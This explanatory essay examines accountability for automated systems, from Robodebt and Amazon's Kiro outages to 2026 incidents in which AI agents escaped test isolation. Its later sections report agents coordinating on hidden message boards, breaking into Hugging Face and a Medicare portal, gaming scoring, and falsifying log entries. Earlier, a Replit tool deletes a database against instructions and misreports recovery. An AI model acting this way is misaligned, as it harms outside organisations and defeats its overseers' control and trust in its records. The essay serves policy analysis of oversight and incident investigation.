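The royal commission was much more powerful than the law firm's review at Cruise. It issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, including the former ministers who had approved and defended the scheme. However, a royal commission can't question anyone until a government appoints it. This one began in August 2022, three months after the party that had created Robodebt lost an election.

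### What has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address how officials had avoided the question of whether the scheme was lawful. It recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point, that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings on social security. The anti-corruption commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

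The government has made less progress on the recommendations about automated decisions. The royal commission wanted it to consider a consistent legal framework for them, a body to audit them, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Publication might have ended Robodebt early, because a welfare lawyer could have seen the problem just by reading that the software divided annual income by 26.

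The attorney-general's department finished consulting on a framework in January 2025 but by November 2026 had still not given a date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill that would require agencies to tell people when they automate a decision, explain the decision and offer a review. The article also describes a tool the government uses to decide how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to correct the result.

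## Coding tools at work and the duty to sign off

Software engineers can usually change or reject anything an AI coding tool produces, unlike Australia's home-care assessors, who cannot correct the result their software gives them. An employer can therefore treat whatever its engineers release as their own work, but this is fair only if they have the time and authority to check it.

### Amazon's cloud interruption

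In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, was interrupted for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The newspaper's original account came from four unnamed people. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of them calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

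Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

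Amazon therefore accepts that AI tools were involved and disputes only whether they were the cause. Both explanations can be true. Tighter access settings would have prevented the deletion, and an engineer who read the tool's plan before letting it proceed would probably have prevented it too. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but few engineers would choose to delete a live environment to fix a fault. According to TechRadar, AWS never released its internal report on the cause, so outsiders cannot check either account.

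The term "user error" also doesn't identify which user made the error. One person may have set up the access and another run the tool, while managers decided whether a colleague had to approve the change. The Decoder reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and that peer review was not mandatory at the time. Amazon has confirmed that it later made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The company had also encouraged engineers to rely on the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and tracked adoption closely.

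The newsletter Last Week in AWS accused Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect Kiro, a product it sells. Amazon did have a commercial reason to blame something other than Kiro. But it named no engineer, so this is a milder case of Elish's moral crumple zone than the Tempe crash was.

The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident linked to AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but the Financial Times quotes Amazon as denying only that the incident had affected a "customer facing AWS service". No public information settles whether a second incident affected AWS.

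### The disputed approval rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to check out or see prices. It was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting. His briefing note, which the Financial Times saw, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

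Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw both versions of the document, and Fortune (2026) attributes the same account to CNBC. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the December incident because reporters read a company document instead of relying on descriptions from unnamed people.

Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

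These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who follows a tool's advice but types the change herself has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. Amazon also described only about a week of outages, while the briefing note covered several months. Neither account shows how many incidents AI tools contributed to over the longer period.

Accounts of the approval rule conflict. The Financial Times reported that Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false and told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that those engineers do not need such approval. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that never took effect. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, press accounts of other internal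 documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" that added "controlled friction" to changes on about 335 critical retail systems.

A sign-off rule needs experienced people to carry it out. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

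### Replit accepts responsibility

Replit, which sells an AI coding tool, responded differently to a similar failure. In July 2025 its tool deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing it, although he had told it to make no further changes. The tool also produced a message wrongly stating that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and apologised. The company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones so that a mistake during development would not affect live data.

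Replit changed its product rather than argue that Lemkin should not have given an experimental tool access to live data. The change protects customers who make the same mistake. Replit also had a strong commercial reason to apologise, because Lemkin was a customer describing the failure to a large online audience. Amazon both developed and deployed Kiro, and the engineers involved were its own employees, so no outside customer was pressing it to find fault with the tool.

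### A mandate to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly engineers at an unnamed software company ordinarily check AI-written code, which these incidents do not show. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code.

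The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
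|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests a human commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company's total output grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

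Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and took about 20 per cent longer to reach a decision after that review. But by the end of the study period about 90 per cent of all pull requests carried the label, so a general decline in review was mostly a decline in the review of AI-written code.

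Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of AI research code from 224 organisations, found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use and typically a somewhat smaller share of those with it. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. These tools were not yet in use in early 2024, so some of these developers were evidently already working with little review.

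### What flat merge and revert rates can show

The company's merge rate barely moved, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. If weaker review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, developers would have had to revert more of it, so these figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden, sharp drop in quality.

The merge figures are much weaker evidence about the reviewing, because a reviewer who reads good code carefully and one who approves it unread produce the same merge rate. The share of pull requests that were merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, which could be due to stricter reviewers, worse code or authors abandoning more of their work.

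Reverts capture only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. They miss undiscovered security holes and faults that engineers repair with new code. A flat revert rate can also hide a growing number of failures, and it is the number that affects customers. If developers revert 1 per cent of changes, 1,000 changes lead to 10 reverts and 3,100 lead to 31.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to fix their AI-written changes soon afterwards. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than within a week of another change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They were busier in general, and there was no clear sign of extra repair work. The researchers could not link a fix to the code it repaired, so they treat this result as suggestive.

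Flat rates could also mean that human review had never caught many serious faults, so losing some of it would do little harm. To find out whether its reviewers catch faults, a company has to test them on changes with known faults, as a bank could test its loan officers.

### Less time for each change

Suppose a senior engineer has five hours a week for reviewing, and her colleagues' output doubles while her reviewing time stays the same. The weekly figures are invented, but the change sizes are the medians He and colleagues found before the mandate and in April 2026.

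| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to review each week | 20 | 40 |
| Minutes for each change | 15 | 7.5 |
| Lines in a typical change | 35 | 61 |
| Seconds for each line | 26 | 7 |

If the reviewer still has five hours a week but must check 40 changes instead of 20, she has half as much time for each change. The changes are also longer, so her time for each line falls by more than 70 per cent. She would need ten hours a week to spend 15 minutes on each change again, and more than 17 to read each line as slowly as before. The lost time may matter less than these figures suggest, because reviewers do not give every line equal attention and some AI-written code is repetitive, but she still cannot check 40 changes as carefully as she checked 20.

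A rule like the one in Treadwell's note would create a lot of work. If five engineers each wrote 44 changes a month, 90 per cent of them with AI, a senior colleague who had to approve the AI-assisted ones would receive about 200 a month. At 15 minutes each, they would take her 50 hours, nearly a third of her working time. If her employer introduces the rule without freeing those hours, she will approve the changes without giving them much attention.

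### Designing a sign-off rule

Employers must first decide which changes need approval. "AI-assisted" is a poor criterion if it describes nearly everything engineers write, and it is hard to enforce. In data from He and colleagues, 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's two main AI tools had submitted work labelled as AI-written. A narrower rule covering only AI-written code would not have covered the one retail incident in which Amazon admits an AI tool played a part.

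A better rule would select changes for review by how much damage they could do and how easily someone could undo them. Deleting live data, altering payments and widening access permissions should need a second person's sign-off, whether or not the engineer used AI. The rule must also cover what a tool does directly to a live system, since a tool may be able to delete an environment without ever submitting a pull request. If one in five of the 200 changes met this standard, the senior engineer could spend 30 minutes on each, or only 20 hours a month.

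Seniority is a less reliable criterion, although experienced engineers are more likely to recognise a dangerous change. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that when people worked with AI, contributors who did not own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. The non-owners' changes may have been simpler, but a company should not assume that reviewers check work more carefully when it comes from people who know the code less well.

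The rule should then set aside time for approval and specify what happens when that time runs out. At the company in the study, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received human comments took at least 73 hours to complete in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip review. A high-risk change should wait if nobody has time to read it. Automated review can catch some faults in the other changes, but a reviewing tool may miss the same faults as the tool that wrote the code.

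An approver also needs to be able to refuse without penalty. Where managers count merged pull requests, each refusal lowers a colleague's count, and time spent on careful review adds nothing to the reviewer's own. Centrelink staff who stopped to question a debt faced the same pressure. Employers can count reviewing as part of an engineer's output and have someone without a delivery target settle disputes. If the author cannot explain a change, that should be enough reason to refuse it, because an engineer who does not understand the code cannot properly answer for it.

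Two people who sign off on the same thing may each rely on the other to check it, so they need different duties. The author could be responsible for whether the code change does what it should, and the approver for whether the team can release it safely and reverse it.

The log should include the instructions the engineer gave the tool, the permissions it had, what it did, what the approver saw, and any refusals and whether anyone overruled them. The time spent on approval is useful but easy to misuse, so the log should also include the length of the queue. If it shows that an engineer approved a change in 40 seconds but not that she had 60 others waiting, she will look careless, and the log will mainly help her employer to blame her.

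### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An employer can decide which employee answers to it for a mistake, but that does not remove its liability to the people the mistake harms. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, applied this principle to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died in 2022. Its answer was that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him the refund. It argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's answer.

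The tribunal rejected both arguments. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Customers had no reason to trust one page more than another, or to check them against each other. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so Air Canada had no employee to blame for it. If an employee had approved it, the airline would ordinarily still have been liable to Moffatt, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. The decision does not bind other courts, and the amount awarded was small.

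## AI laboratories reviewing their own incidents, 2026

In 2026 several AI laboratories discovered that models they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The laboratories mostly decided for themselves who would examine these incidents and what the examiners could see, whereas Air Canada had to defend its chatbot before a tribunal it had not chosen.

The best-documented case involves OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

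### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit security flaws in software. An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

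Many of the agents got around their isolation and began leaving messages for one another. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. No person had directed them to do this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
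| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
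| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity inside its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish their reports |

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

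### The warnings OpenAI missed

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the more serious discovery of 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They repaired the damaged service and let the tests resume. At Cruise, too, the people dealing with regulators lacked facts that their colleagues had.

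The on-call staff were in a much better position than a safety driver. They had days to act, and stopping the test would only have delayed OpenAI's work and wasted some computing time. By Bainbridge's criterion, the shutdown should probably have been automatic.

OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards automatic shutdown. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the test. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

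OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment knowing which failure the monitoring had to catch, as Uber did when it simulated the Tempe crash. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test after the 27 June alert.

The test itself contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also had plenty of time, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by unintended means.

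### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company twice invited them back to see more data. Two of them work for METR, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

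| | OpenAI's own review | METR and Redwood's review |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Subject | Security failures, training, the company's response and its remedies | Seven agreed questions, mainly about what the agents did and why |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems, records and staff | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
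| Control of the published text | OpenAI | The reviewers, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's explanation, reported by The Decoder in July, was that they had broken in to steal solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so better protection for the answers would probably not have prevented the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version did not check for this.

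The reviewers could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's investigation and remedies were adequate. The 27 June alert fell within the agreed dates, but the reviewers had no mandate to find out why staff had let the test continue.

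The reviewers' evidence was also less secure than the logs from Uber's car, which the NTSB did not have to check for tampering by the car itself. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, apparently as small experiments. The reviewers found no sign of larger falsification but could not rule it out.

The three reviewers had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysing agents made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. The reviewers checked what they could, but were not confident that they would have noticed deliberate deception. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would be a useful check.

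Wijk and colleagues took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings. Their openness about the pressure makes the report more credible, but any reviewer who depends on an invitation will face the same pressure.

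### The Medicare portal and the delays

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

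OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without raising the subject, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later admitted at a parliamentary hearing that the company should have told those affected much sooner.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

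| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 to 13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Developer finds its model responsible | 20 July | By 12 August | By 30 July |
| Developer tells the affected party | 20 July | 10 September | |
| Developer tells the public | 21 July | Later in September | 30 July |
| Event to public disclosure | 10 days | About three months | At least three months for the earliest |

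Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack fastest, but Hugging Face had already detected and published it. No outsider had noticed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and at least another 29 to report. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay in reporting. If the United States' five-day reporting rule for serious road crashes had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 17 August, two weeks before Altman met the deputy prime minister.

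OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went looking for incidents. As with carmakers' crash reports, a company that looks harder will report more incidents, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of which laboratory is safest.

### Who set the limits of the tests

The Australian government called the culprit "a rogue AI agent" in a press release quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That description puts the blame on the software, as press coverage did after the Therac-25 overdoses, and leaves out the company that gave the agent its task and access. OpenAI's technical report attributes the Hugging Face attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks and the agents' persistence, and does not blame any named employee.

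The claim that the incident was "unexpected" is hard to accept. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, but its staff had seen agents escape their limits in May and again in June. By Thompson's standard, OpenAI should have known that errors of this kind were probable. It also decided when to run the test, which safeguards to switch off and whether to continue after the warnings.

Responsibility is more divided when several organisations contribute to a test. ExploitGym's developers unintentionally included the impossible tasks, while OpenAI chose how long agents could spend on them. The description of Anthropic's tests as "misconfigured" does not identify who configured them. Amazon's explanation of its cloud interruption had the same omission.

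Some laboratories also use outside testers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI considers incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a private testing firm, separate from the Hugging Face attack. When an outside firm builds the test environment and the developer supplies a model with its safeguards off, each can blame the other if the model escapes. Both parties should agree beforehand who controls the internet connection, who watches the alerts and who can stop the test without asking permission.

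### Pauses, evaluators and auditors

OpenAI stopped the test and locked away the research model. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It also delayed its largest training runs. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

These steps required sacrifices, which makes them more convincing than an apology. But OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models. Either OpenAI had not applied the July remedies to that part of its systems, or they had not worked there.

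A safety case could make such a weakness visible before a test begins. Suppose a company claims that no agent in the test can reach an outside system. It supports the claim by having its own staff and strongest models try to break out, and agrees that a single escape will refute it. At OpenAI, the unauthorised internet access that staff saw in late May would have refuted the claim more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would then have had to fix the problem or explain in writing why it was going ahead.

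In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators already inside could see warnings as they arrive, whereas METR and Redwood came after the attack. The value of these inside evaluators will depend on whether they can report problems outside the company without its consent.

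On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and two other companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would break a promise but not the law.

### Inquiries in Australia and the United States

In October, an Australian parliamentary committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

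On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate, rapid review. One asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. Stanciuc (2026), however, reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that AI companies would have to report hacks. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

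The proposals include a regulator that could test models and impose penalties, with some protection for companies that report promptly. The government will also consider a new crime. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* explains that a developer could be guilty if it had not taken reasonable measures to prevent harm done by its model. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone had told the model to cause the harm.

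The rapid review has weaknesses of its own. Government bodies carried it out, including Services Australia, whose staff had taken a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email. The government published the recommendations but not the findings. Australian police have not investigated OpenAI because nobody formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question.

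The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. It also reports further incidents at Anthropic that month, including one in which a model sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police.

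### An accident investigator for AI

Neither country appears to have a public body that can investigate AI laboratories the way the NTSB investigates accidents, by choosing a case, demanding the evidence and publishing its own account of the cause. The FTC can demand documents, but it looks for violations of consumer law, so it could find that a company's marketing was misleading without asking why on-call staff let a test continue. Australia's planned regulator might investigate incidents, but it would then be judging events that its own standards had failed to prevent.

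The main argument for creating an investigator is that the company would no longer set the scope of the review. An investigator could have started with the first signs in May, interviewed the staff who handled the June alert and gone on to examine the breach of OpenAI's own network, which METR and Redwood had to leave out. It would not need to stay on good terms with OpenAI to get access to the next incident. It could also compare companies. Wijk and colleagues mention that other developers' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and one laboratory's review of itself is unlikely to explain a problem that several share.

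Compulsory investigation might discourage companies from searching for incidents. OpenAI might not have searched billions of old runs if each discovery could lead to an investigation. Aviation and road safety partly address this problem by keeping investigation separate from punishment. Lawmakers could protect prompt reports, as Australia proposes, and penalise companies that conceal incidents or fail to keep records. Companies would still have an incentive not to look, so lawmakers would also need to require regular searches.

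Secrecy is a harder problem because people could use a full public file on a hacking incident to repeat it, and the file might reveal how a company trains its models. An investigator could publish the causes and the company's decisions immediately, and withhold technical details until the affected organisations had repaired the flaws. The reviewers should decide what to withhold after hearing the company's objections.

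An investigator would also need people who understand these models and enough computing power to search the records. METR and Redwood's six days of work suggest that this is feasible but expensive, and that a public body would depend on AI tools whose work it could not fully check. Many people with this expertise work for the laboratories or recently left them, and an investigator could call on them under rules like those of the NTSB's party system.

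These objections are better reasons for limiting an investigator's work than for having no investigator. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, too many for an investigator to examine every one. Investigations could sensibly be limited to incidents in which a laboratory's agent enters someone else's system without permission. Companies could continue to review escapes that stayed inside their own networks, provided they logged them where the investigator could read them. That log would have included OpenAI's May and June warnings.
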